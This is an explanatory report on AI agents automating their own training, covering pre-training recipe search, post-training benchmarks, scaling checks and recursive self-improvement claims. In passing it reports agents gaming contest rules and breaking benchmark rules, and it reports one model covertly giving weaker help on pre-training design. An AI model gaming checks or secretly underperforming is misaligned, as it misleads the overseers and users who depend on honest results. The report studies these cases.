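# How AI agents could automate their own training: pre-training, post-training, inference and the harness

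## What the four parts are and what a closed loop would be

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to carry out a task over many steps. The model reads the task, chooses an action such as running a command or editing a file, gets the result back as text, and chooses again until it finishes or hits a limit. Most of the work of making such an agent also happens at a computer, where people write code, launch experiments and read the results. Agents now do a good part of that work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that entered its codebase by May 2026. If agents came to do all of the work, one generation could build the next without people. This prospect is usually called recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic says it has not happened yet and may never happen.

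The work divides into four parts. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, produces a base model by teaching it to predict text and other data. Post-training uses examples, preferences and rewards to turn the base model into a useful assistant or agent. Inference is running the trained model to get output, including the computation it uses to reason before answering. The harness is the software around the model: its prompts, tools, memory, control loop and any helper agents.

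### From raw text to a working agent

The leading companies publish little about how they train their models, so a smaller model is easier to follow. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in late 2025 with its data, code and intermediate versions, and the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how long each stage took. The larger of the two models has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

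For pre-training, the team first collected about 9 trillion tokens (word fragments) of cleaned text from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. They removed duplicates, converted the PDFs to plain text, and decided how much of each source to use, repeating the better material. They also chose the design of the network and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The main run covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 9.5 days on 512 H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and another 35 days on 1,024 of them. Two short stages followed, one on material rich in mathematics, code and instructions, the other on long documents. Pre-training took about 47 days in total and cost roughly $2.3 million at the team's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

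Nobody can afford to test every idea that way. The Olmo team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and tested many data choices on models of 1 billion or fewer. Even small runs can be slow. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, which took 15 days on eight H100s. That is 2,880 chip-hours, or under $6,000 at the same price, so the time is a bigger problem than the money. Small models also score no better than chance on many mathematics and coding tests. Ettinger and colleagues therefore measured how much probability a small model assigned to the correct answer, which changes visibly long before the model can produce that answer. A pre-training researcher thus waits days or weeks for a result about a small model.

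A base model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Olmo 3's post-training had three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples, including long written-out reasoning. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, which can come from a program that checks the answer. The three steps took about nine days in total. The team says the theory of post-training is less developed, so it ran each step several times with different settings. For fine-tuning, it tried four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, each on 256 chips, then spent about 12 hours evaluating the results and choosing a version. Reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to technical failures. Post-training therefore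 gives feedback within days, though longer runs can improve the model further. The team later got a stronger model by continuing its best run for 21 days on 224 chips, which cost about $225,000 in computing.

The run took 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, and it cost $2.75 million. That figure covers applying the recipe but not the research that produced it. The author list includes 30 core contributors. If each spent even half a year on the project, the eight-week run depended on 15 person-years of work, and this labour is most of what agents might take over.

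Inference costs money every time someone uses the model. Inference engineering consists of writing faster code for the chips, storing the parameters at lower precision, serving many requests together, and deciding how much reasoning to allow per answer. Some of the work begins earlier, in the design of the network. For example, three of every four layers in Olmo 3 attend to only the last 4,096 tokens, partly to keep inference affordable. Testing a change mostly costs staff time, because an engineer can time the new code and compare its output with the old code's as soon as it runs. The test takes minutes or hours, though a rare loss of quality can take longer to detect.

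Changing the harness requires no training, because it is ordinary software that a person or an agent can edit. Most of the cost of a change comes from running the agent on enough tasks to see a difference. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files, and let it rewrite its own harness. Full tests were expensive, so they tried each new version on 10 tasks first and tested it further only if it looked promising.

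### From proof to testing

The idea of machines that build better machines is older than any of these techniques. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines". He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would make the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* reproduces the passage, and Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* also quotes the condition. Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

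The argument assumes a machine that already beats people at everything, and it leaves out how long each new design takes and what it costs. Today's claims are about agents that are good at some steps of the work and poor at others, and for these agents time and cost matter a great deal.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave self-improvement an exact form. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also holds a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, what it knows of its environment, and a utility function. Typically the utility is the reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

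u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's internal state, Env the state of its surroundings, r(t) the reward at step t, and T the last step. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the code and a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. The machine switches to the new code only when it has both, and the rewrite may replace the proof searcher too. Leaving the code alone includes the option to keep searching and find something better later, so a rewrite that passes is the best choice available, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

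To keep this guarantee, the machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Some improvements will be impossible to prove even in principle, because Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Many more will take too much time or memory to prove. For agents built on language models, this second problem rules out nearly every improvement. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a new testing tool, which might help one agent and confuse another, depending on how its model was trained. No one has axioms from which to derive the tool's effect on a given agent.

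So their system, named after Schmidhuber's, tests its changes. An agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature, writes it into its own code, and is then tested on a set of programming problems. Versions that still run and can still edit code go into an archive, from which the system picks the next agents to modify. Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a test made of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model did not change. Unlike a proof, which would have covered every situation the axioms describe, a test result covers only the tasks in the test, so any claim about other tasks is an inference.

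### Three claims that sound alike

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write the process of improvement as one equation:

X(k+1) = I(k)( X(k); Φ(k) )

X is what changes, which may be a model or a harness, and k is its version number. Φ is the feedback. I is the improver, meaning whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies the changes. This notation helps separate three claims that are often confused.

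The weakest is that AI helps people build AI. People remain a necessary part of I, however much of the code the model writes. Anthropic's 80% figure belongs here, since people still set the goals. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) classifies a system whose changes people validate and apply as only a precursor to self-improvement.

A stronger claim is that a system has improved itself, meaning that it made a lasting change to its own model or harness and X got better. It may do this once or many times. As long as I stays the same, an unchanged process is producing a better product. This can be very useful, but the process can run out of improvements to find.

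Recursive self-improvement requires the improver itself to get better, so that the next change comes faster or is worth more. Being allowed to edit the improver is not enough, because an edit can also make it worse. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a test that would settle whether the improver got better, which is to give the earlier and later versions the same starting system and budget, then compare the successors they produce. Of the 26 studies in the paper's audit that claimed a better improver, only four had made this comparison.

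The Darwin Gödel Machine shows why the line is hard to draw. The agent that solves the programming problems also edits the code, so a better programmer should be a better editor. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption. Their system beat a version in which the original agent did all the editing, which supports the assumption. But the two runs were soon working on different code, so the comparison does not isolate the skill of the later editors. The rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents also never changed. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a follow-up in which the system can also rewrite the procedure for proposing changes, with a control run that keeps the original procedure.

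### Four questions for any claim

Reports of an automated step usually leave out which of the three claims it supports. Four questions identify the claim, and surveys have based grading scales on similar questions.

1. Who chose the goal? Picking a problem and deciding what counts as success is a separate job from solving it. Anthropic reports that its models still trail people by a wide margin here.
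2. Who did the work? A model may write all the code while a person finds the data, restarts the crashed run and throws out the bad attempts.
3. Who judged the result? It may be a person, a fixed test or the system's own opinion. In a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, found that nearly all sit in between: a program or model produces the score, and people audit the outcome and decide what to deploy.
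4. Did the gain reach the next builder? Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the "self" in self-improvement is. If an agent improves a small test model and nobody uses that model to build anything, the agent is no better at its job than before.

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak model's own level, to 100%, the strong model's level after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the rubric used to score the results, while the agents designed and ran every experiment. The method did not carry over cleanly to the large models Anthropic actually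 deploys, so most of the gain did not reach the next builder. The experiment is strong evidence on the second question but provides little on the fourth.

In a closed loop, the answers for every generation would be "an AI system" to the first three questions and "yes" to the fourth. This standard is stricter than that of Chen, Wang and Qu, who call a loop closed once the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. They take the goal as given.

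### How a gain in one part could speed up the others

Improvements in each of the four parts can help improve the others. In pre-training, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) used a changed network design and matched the prediction error of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with 35% fewer tokens, and so with 35% less computing. A developer can use the saved computing for more test runs, more attempts at post-training, or a stronger base model. A stronger base model will in turn write better inference and harness code.

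Better post-training makes the agent a more capable programmer and experimenter, so it can do more of the work of filtering data, writing chip code and repairing its own harness. More efficient inference lets the same chips run more agents at once. It also shortens training directly, because reinforcement learning and evaluation both require the model to write long answers. A better harness lets an unchanged model finish longer tasks. It also leaves records of successful work, which post-training can use as examples.

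*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* warns that improving one part may not improve the whole system, either because the bottleneck is elsewhere or because the changed part no longer fits the rest. For example, faster inference doesn't fix a shortage of good data. The parts also differ in how soon an improvement takes effect, and these delays strongly affect how fast progress can accelerate. An agent can use a new harness on its next task, but a better pre-training recipe doesn't help any agent until a new base model exists, which for Olmo 3 took 47 days of training and nine more of post-training.

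## Pre-training: finding better training recipes and testing whether they scale

A pre-training team, like the one behind Olmo 3, compares recipes on small models and uses the best one for the large run, though it may not work as well at that scale. A recipe includes the data, the network design, the optimizer (the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the parameters) and the hyperparameters (numbers that someone sets in advance, such as the learning rate). Engineers also write code that runs the recipe fast and monitor the large run for weeks. Agents have publicly worked on every part of the recipe, but almost always on models with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters.

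### Choosing the data

There is no public evidence of agents assembling a pre-training corpus from scratch, which requires crawling, licensing and cleaning. Agents have instead chosen among documents that people had already collected. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to pick the best 2.6% of the 553 million documents in ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token collection that Nvidia had already filtered and weighted. They gave the agent measurements of each document, such as its length, its topic, how varied its wording was, and how easily a small language model could predict it.

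The agent wrote a program that selected documents. The system then trained a 125-million-parameter model on a sample of the selection four times, to average out random variation. Each run took about ten minutes on one H100. Over 200 rounds, the agent saw the score and revised its program. The best program favoured predictable text mainly where the wording was also varied, because boilerplate is predictable too. It filled a third of its budget with randomly chosen documents to keep the selection broad.

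Three filtering methods designed by people produced models that predicted unseen text worse than a model trained on randomly selected text, probably because Nvidia had already removed most of the bad text from ClimbMix. The agent's program beat random selection by 0.1%, which is a tiny but real difference at this size. Switching from an older collection to ClimbMix, as a volunteer suggested, had cut a similar model's training time by 27%.

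### Architecture, optimizer and settings

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a simple loop called autoresearch. An agent gets a training script and one score to improve. It edits the script, trains a small model for five minutes, keeps the edit if the score improves, and tries again. According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up training of a larger model by 11%.

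Karpathy's own notes confirm the 11% figure. He maintains nanochat, a small open project for training language models, and its *Leaderboard* tracks how long eight H100s need to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on 22 tests. The agent developed its changes on a 12-layer model. When Karpathy applied them to a 24-layer model, the time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. He had already tuned the project by hand, so the agent found improvements that an expert had missed. The agent searched alone, but Karpathy chose the goal and the metric and ran the test at the larger size.

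A second round cut the time to 1.65 hours. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that he had told the agent to look for ideas in another public project, and that it found two helpful changes to the network's architecture and did "a bunch of tuning". Without such a hint, he said, the agent defaults to something like hyperparameter tuning.

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible. It has become the main testing ground for agents that work on pre-training because people have worked on it for two years and the records are public. In one track, contestants may change only the optimizer, the initial parameter values and a few settings, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target error.

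Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger search on that track. Two agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, made about 10,000 runs over two weeks and used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Even at the $2 an hour that the Olmo team assumed for an older chip, that would cost $28,000. When the agents began, the best public record was 3,225 steps, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. By the end, people had reached 2,990 steps and the Claude agent had reached 2,930.

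The agents depended heavily on those people. A key part of Claude's record was an optimizer change that a human contestant had just published, and Claude found it only because the staff had to restart the agent. The staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. In one phase, the staff required every idea to be new, and neither agent could improve on the baseline.

Prime Intellect then tested 18 models without internet access for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026. The models started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap. GPT-5.5, whose agent had reached 2,950 in May when it could draw on other people's work, reached only 3,234, though it also had far less time. Newer models evidently need less help. But every winning ingredient resembled something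 in the published literature, which the models may well have seen in training. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that agents in three other training contests also improved every recipe by combining known techniques.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimated that a 1% speed-up in the contest takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates for the rest. It then gave six agents up to $10,000 each to improve a record of about 86 seconds on the contest's main track. When METR retested the results, Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have gained about 4%. The estimate is rough, and METR thinks its harness wasted money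 on experiments. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50–60% of the speed-up from the two best agents, and thought their changes "less useful for helping out on other models".

Agents have improved since. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found no improvement, but Fable cut the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.83. That time excludes the part of its apparent gain that came from gaming the rules, which people had to remove.

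Long searches also tend to produce smaller gains as they go on. In one set of logs that *Rehearse* (2026) analyses, 70% of the changes an agent tried in its first two rounds helped, by 3.6% on average. From the sixth round on, 43% helped, by 0.3% on average.

### Writing the training code

Some speed-ups make the same calculations run faster without changing the recipe. Anthropic has tested this skill with every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Data Science Dojo reports nearly 70 times for the later Mythos 5, on what appears to be the same test.

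Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a real-world training speed-up, because the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. METR's agents started from nanoGPT code that people had already spent an estimated 1,650 hours on, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 gained only 1.5%. Experts have also spent years on the code behind frontier runs, so gains there are likely to be much closer to the nanoGPT figure. Claude's progress over time is more informative. On the same task, it went from slightly below a skilled person's result to far above it in a year.

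### Changing how a model learns

Two changes that each save 2% on a benchmark can differ greatly in value, because some settings have to be tuned again for each new model size, while a new algorithm can go into every later run. According to Karpathy's notes, nanochat originally used a batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update) of half a million tokens, which suited a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with a million. The Muon optimizer, by contrast, was invented for the nanoGPT contest, and developers of far larger models have since adopted it.

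Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, base their case for recursive self-improvement on this difference. Faster code cannot exceed the limits of the chip, and the supply of human text is finite. A better learning algorithm gets more capability from the same computing in every later run, including the run that trains the next agent. They argue that if gains are to compound, most of the compounding has to come from algorithms. The contrast is a little too sharp, since better data filtering also carries over to later runs. But it explains why an agent that only tunes settings is weak evidence for a closed loop. The paper also cites a study in which autoresearch's edits behaved like hyperparameter search and performed worse than two standard tuning programs that use no language model.

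Their benchmark tests whether agents can do better than tuning. It has ten research repositories, each with a different kind of training algorithm. An agent has four hours on one B300, a recent Nvidia chip, to read the code, change it and test ideas against a quick, approximate score. It submits only the code, which the researchers run from a clean start for up to 12 hours. An evaluator that the agent never had access to then scores the resulting model. The researchers run the original code the same way, so any difference comes from the agent's changes. The ten tasks include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, image generation and removing surplus parameters, but not language-model pre-training, so the results concern algorithm design in general.

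A score of 0.1 means that the agent matched the original algorithm, and 1.0 is the best possible score. The average over 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. These averages make the results look worse than they are, because some tasks have a maximum score that no model can reach. On one task, reaching it would require predicting every word with certainty. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent scored below the original algorithm.

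Chi and colleagues then had a language model sort the submissions by what they changed. Of the 263 that made a recognisable change, 141 changed only settings of the run, such as its length or learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example by using a different training objective, and scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Stronger agents attempted such changes more often, so part of the gap is due to the agents rather than the kind of change. When the researchers raised the amount of reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score roughly doubled.

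The most successful of these changes came in a puzzle task where the original code used reinforcement learning and the model solved 17% of puzzles. Several agents instead generated many puzzles, labelled every step with the best move, and trained the model to imitate the solutions. The model then solved every puzzle. Imitation learning is an old idea, but the agents had to diagnose the problem correctly to choose it, and most submissions involved no attempt at a diagnosis.

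### Testing whether a gain survives at scale

Researchers predict the results of a large run with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to small runs. A common form is:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the prediction error on unseen text, and C is the training compute, roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. E is the part of the error that more compute can't remove. A sets the size of the rest, and α sets how fast it shrinks as C grows. The team trains a series of increasingly large models, fits the three constants to the results, and uses them to predict the error at the size it plans to build.

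In the data-selection experiment, Meng and colleagues retested two of the agent's programs on models up to 11 times larger than the one used in the search. The agent had found program A by minimising prediction error and program B by maximising scores on the 22 tests. The table shows prediction error in bits per byte, where lower is better. The computing column is calculated from the reported parameter and token counts.

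| Parameters | Computing (smallest run = 1) | Random selection | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1 | 0.9484 | 0.9475 | 0.9529 |
| 286 million | 7 | 0.8477 | 0.8473 | 0.8474 |
| 537 million | 31 | 0.7806 | 0.7802 | 0.7791 |
| 897 million | 108 | 0.7346 | 0.7349 | 0.7334 |
| 1.4 billion | 242 | 0.7055 | 0.7065 | 0.7064 |

A good fit to the first four results for random selection is L = 0.40 + 0.549 × C^(−0.106), where C is measured in multiples of the smallest run. It predicts 0.707 for the largest model, and the measured value was 0.7055. This 0.2% error is excellent for planning, and part of it may be because the largest model trained on slightly fewer tokens per parameter. But the error is larger than the difference between the recipes at that size, so a team can't choose between them using the curve for only one. It has to train both at every size and track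 how the gap changes.

The same curve converts small differences in error into equivalent amounts of computing. At 125 million parameters, program A's lead of 0.0009 is equivalent to about 1.5% more computing, but the lead is gone by 897 million. Program B looks like a failure on the smallest model, then beats random selection at the two middle sizes by the equivalent of 3–4% more computing. A team that judged by prediction error on the smallest model would have discarded the better program. At 1.4 billion parameters neither program beats random selection, though the small deficits are within the noise. Program B scored higher on the 22 tests at that size, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's claim that its recipes transfer across scales therefore holds only up to 897 million parameters, and at that size only for program B.

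A change that helps in every test can also do harm at larger scales. Suppose a change lowers A by 1% but raises E by 0.002, perhaps because it speeds up early learning but reduces precision later. Under the fitted curve, it would reduce the error by 0.0035 on the smallest model and by 0.001 on the largest. It would start to increase the error at about 14,000 times the compute of the smallest run, which is beyond the largest run in this experiment. Five-minute experiments are especially prone to this problem because they favor changes that speed up early learning.

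The effect of a training technique can reverse between a small model and a larger one. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that designed image classifiers, first with 5.8 million parameters and then with 22 million. Blending pairs of training images lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points and raised the larger model's by 0.77. The larger model also had to distinguish 100 kinds of object instead of 10, so size was not the only difference. The agent reused its settings from the small model and retested them only after a person prompted it.

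By contrast, autoresearch's 20 changes helped a 12-layer model and still helped a 24-layer one that takes about 35 times as much computing. This is the best public case of an agent's pre-training gains holding up at a larger size, though the larger model has only about 1.4 billion parameters.

Confirming a gain can take more computing than finding it. Training one recipe at all five sizes in the table takes as much computing as 389 of the smallest runs. Comparing a new recipe with the old one, with three runs of each at every size, takes as much as about 2,300, while the agent's whole 200-round search took as much as 800. Even the largest model in the table is far below the target scale, since the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used about 40,000 times as much computing. METR notes that researchers may not learn how well a pre-training algorithm works for frontier models until they have spent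 millions of dollars on computing.

Better predictions could save some of that money. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports that training one 486-million-parameter model takes about 45 hours on a B200 chip. It describes a cheaper way to train research agents, using feedback from a second language model that predicts the results of runs. Such predictions could also help an agent choose what to test, but someone would still have to pay for runs to confirm them, because predictions learned from small models, like the small models' own results, may not hold for larger models.

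### The large run

Once the large run starts, someone has to keep it running. Chips fail, the error sometimes jumps, and someone must decide whether to continue, go back to a saved version or change a setting. In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude took about two hours to trace the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirm a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days. The example shows that Claude can repair infrastructure, but not whether it can judge if a model is learning properly.

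No developer has published evidence of an agent choosing the recipe for a frontier pre-training run or taking charge of one. But Anthropic thought its models were useful enough in this area to restrict them. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 at first gave users deliberately weaker help, without telling them, when they asked it to design pre-training pipelines or large-scale training infrastructure. Anthropic has since modified the restriction.

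## Post-training: turning a base model into a useful one

Post-training usually turns the base model into an assistant in three steps, as it did for Olmo 3: supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, preference optimization on pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with a reward.

The first step is to get training examples. A team can take them from public datasets, pay people to write them, or have a stronger model generate them, which is called distillation. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes current practice as many rounds of training, each using new model-written answers.

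Each stage of post-training saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, and someone has to pick one. According to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, developers use benchmark scores to make all their training decisions, from the mix of data to the checkpoint they ship. They need the scores because a run can look healthy without improving the model. *Trains but Doesn't Learn* (Ding and Zhan, 2026) describes runs in which the training error falls and every signal looks normal, but the finished model is no better than the base model.

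Agents can now do all of these jobs to some degree. How well they do them depends heavily on whether they know in advance how the result will be measured.

### Training for one named test

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the easier version, in which they know which test they will be scored on. An agent gets one base model, one test and ten hours on one H100. It has internet access but no starter code or data. It may use any method, as long as it doesn't train on the test's own questions, change the scoring code or fine-tune a different model. A language model checks each run for cheating, and a run that fails the check gets the base model's score.

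The benchmark has four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven tests, which makes 28 combinations. The tests cover competition mathematics (AIME), school arithmetic (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), short Python functions (HumanEval), calling a software function with the right arguments (BFCL), creative writing (Arena-Hard) and medical conversations (HealthBench). The overall score averages each test over the four base models, then gives test i the weight

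w(i) = 1 / ( instruct(i) − base(i) )

Here base(i) is the score of the base models before post-training, and instruct(i) is the score of the official versions post-trained by the models' developers. Rank and colleagues then scale the weights to add up to one. Closing the whole gap between the two scores on any test therefore adds 6.2 points to the overall score, whether the gap is 27.5 points, as in competition mathematics, or 83.5, as in function calling. The base models score 7.5 overall and the official versions 51.1.

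In the paper's results from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent. It scored 23.2, which is 36% of the way from the base models' score to that of the official models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months earlier, scored 9.9. But the base models score 18.1 without further training if the prompt contains a few worked examples, so a large part of the job is to teach the answer format. Opus 4.6's lead over that baseline comes entirely from function calling, and on the other six tests combined, the models it trained did slightly worse than the baseline.

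Function calling is also where agents first beat professional teams. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's own version, although the same agent broke the rules in some of its other function-calling runs. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for the official version, which Hugging Face had post-trained for tool use. The test requires a single correctly written call, so a program can mark it immediately and a small model can learn the pattern in hours.

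Scores have risen quickly since. In the ICML conference version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scored 27.9. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's team released version 1.1 in July 2026 to make cheating harder, and that judging rules for version 1.2 followed in September. On version 1.1, *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists 36.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest of the nine general-purpose agents it compares. Its own system, built on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, scored 39.0. The test did not get easier, since GPT-5.4 went from 20.2 on the old version to 19.0 on the new one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 21.6 to 22.0.

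| Test | Base models | Opus 4.6, March | GPT-5.6 Sol, v1.1 | TrainExplorer, v1.1 | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Function calling | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Graduate science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| School arithmetic | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
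| Medical conversations | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Python functions | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Weighted score | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 66% of the gap overall, but only 21% in competition mathematics and 36% in creative writing, where a better answer format helps little. Rank and colleagues expected that agents would need distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods to get close to the official models. Some agents have started to distil. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger model as a teacher in 10 of its 28 runs, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so mostly for writing and medical conversations, where no simple program can mark the answers.

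### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues published a condensed log of one run, in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. The agent wrote a to-do list, checked the time and the chip, and tested the base model on 20 problems, where it scored 0%. The agent then found a public set of coding exercises on the web and wrote a fine-tuning script. To keep the model from memorising the answers, the script dropped any exercise containing one of more than 70 function names from the test.

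The agent then started training on all 203,178 examples. The command timed out after nearly six hours, with the run 38% complete and nine more hours needed. The agent could have seen early on from the progress display that the run would not finish in time. With just under four hours left, it cut the data to 20,000 examples and doubled the batch size, and the second run finished.

At first the agent could not test the result, because Gemma 3 also handles images and the software expected a settings file that was missing. The agent worked this out from the error message and downloaded the file, and the model scored 28.7% on 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained once more, on up to 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3%. The run took 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes, and cost $4.62 in model fees.

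The agent recovered from both failures without help, and its filter was a precaution people sometimes forget. But its planning mistake used up more than half of the available time.

### Giving agents what engineers already know

Experienced engineers have learned to avoid many of the mistakes agents make in post-training. Gao and colleagues examined 100 runs by frontier models on similar tasks. In 23 of them, the trained model did not stop properly because the agent had mishandled the marker that ends an answer. In 22, the agent used too little data.

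*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turns such experience into procedures an agent must follow. Before building a dataset, the agent must read the test's scoring script and match the format. It must make a small trial run before a large one and do all its training through one established software package. After each test, it reads 15 randomly chosen answers and decides whether the main failures come from the data, the training or the prompt format. It records the result in a log that it uses to plan the next round.

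With these procedures, GPT-5.4 rose from 23.2 to 26.9 on PostTrainBench and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 12.1 to 19.6, both on a slower chip than the official one. The weaker agent gained twice as much, as one would expect if the procedures supply knowledge it lacks. Yu and colleagues also removed the procedures one group at a time, using a single base model. The agent scored 32.6 with the full set, 26.7 with no procedures, and only 20.2 when just the training procedures were removed. A partial set may be worse than none, but scores on this benchmark vary by about two points between runs even when averaged over all 28 combinations, and these scores average only seven.

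*TrainExplorer* draws on a library of more than 300 papers. One agent lists promising methods from the library, and the others then change one part of the recipe at a time to see which changes help. The same language model scored 31.7 in an ordinary harness, 7.3 points lower than in *TrainExplorer*. In both systems, people did part of the work in advance by writing the procedures or the papers, so the scores overstate what the agents could work out alone. This doesn't matter if the aim is to get post-training done, because written know-how takes almost no effort to reuse.

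### Choosing data and designing rewards

An agent that controls the whole process can fail at any step, and researchers cannot tell which one from the final score. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixed the training code and the scoring, and let agents choose only the training data and a few settings. Four agents each had 16 hours and $500 of training services for each of six tests to improve a 35-billion-parameter base model. All four could use Claude Opus 4.8 to write worked solutions.

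The best agent on each test raised the model's score, from 12% to 46% on a set of real software bugs, from 30% to 53% on the 2026 AIME, and from 1% to 20% on Terminal-Bench, a test of long command-line tasks. No agent was best on every test, and in 4 of the 24 combinations of agent and test, the trained model scored below the base model. Meng, Du and colleagues ran each combination only once, and the agents chose their checkpoints using the same questions used for the final score, so the individual figures are uncertain and perhaps a little high.

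Agents made uneven use of feedback. In 14 of the 24 combinations, a later attempt beat the first. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 15% on AIME for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%. The paper puts more stress on the 23 cases in which an agent continued after its best attempt. In 18 of them, the last attempt was worse than the best. That figure overstates the problem, because by definition no later attempt can beat the best one, and the agent can still submit the earlier checkpoint. Continuing does waste money, though. On Terminal-Bench, agents spent between $24 and $97 after their best attempt.

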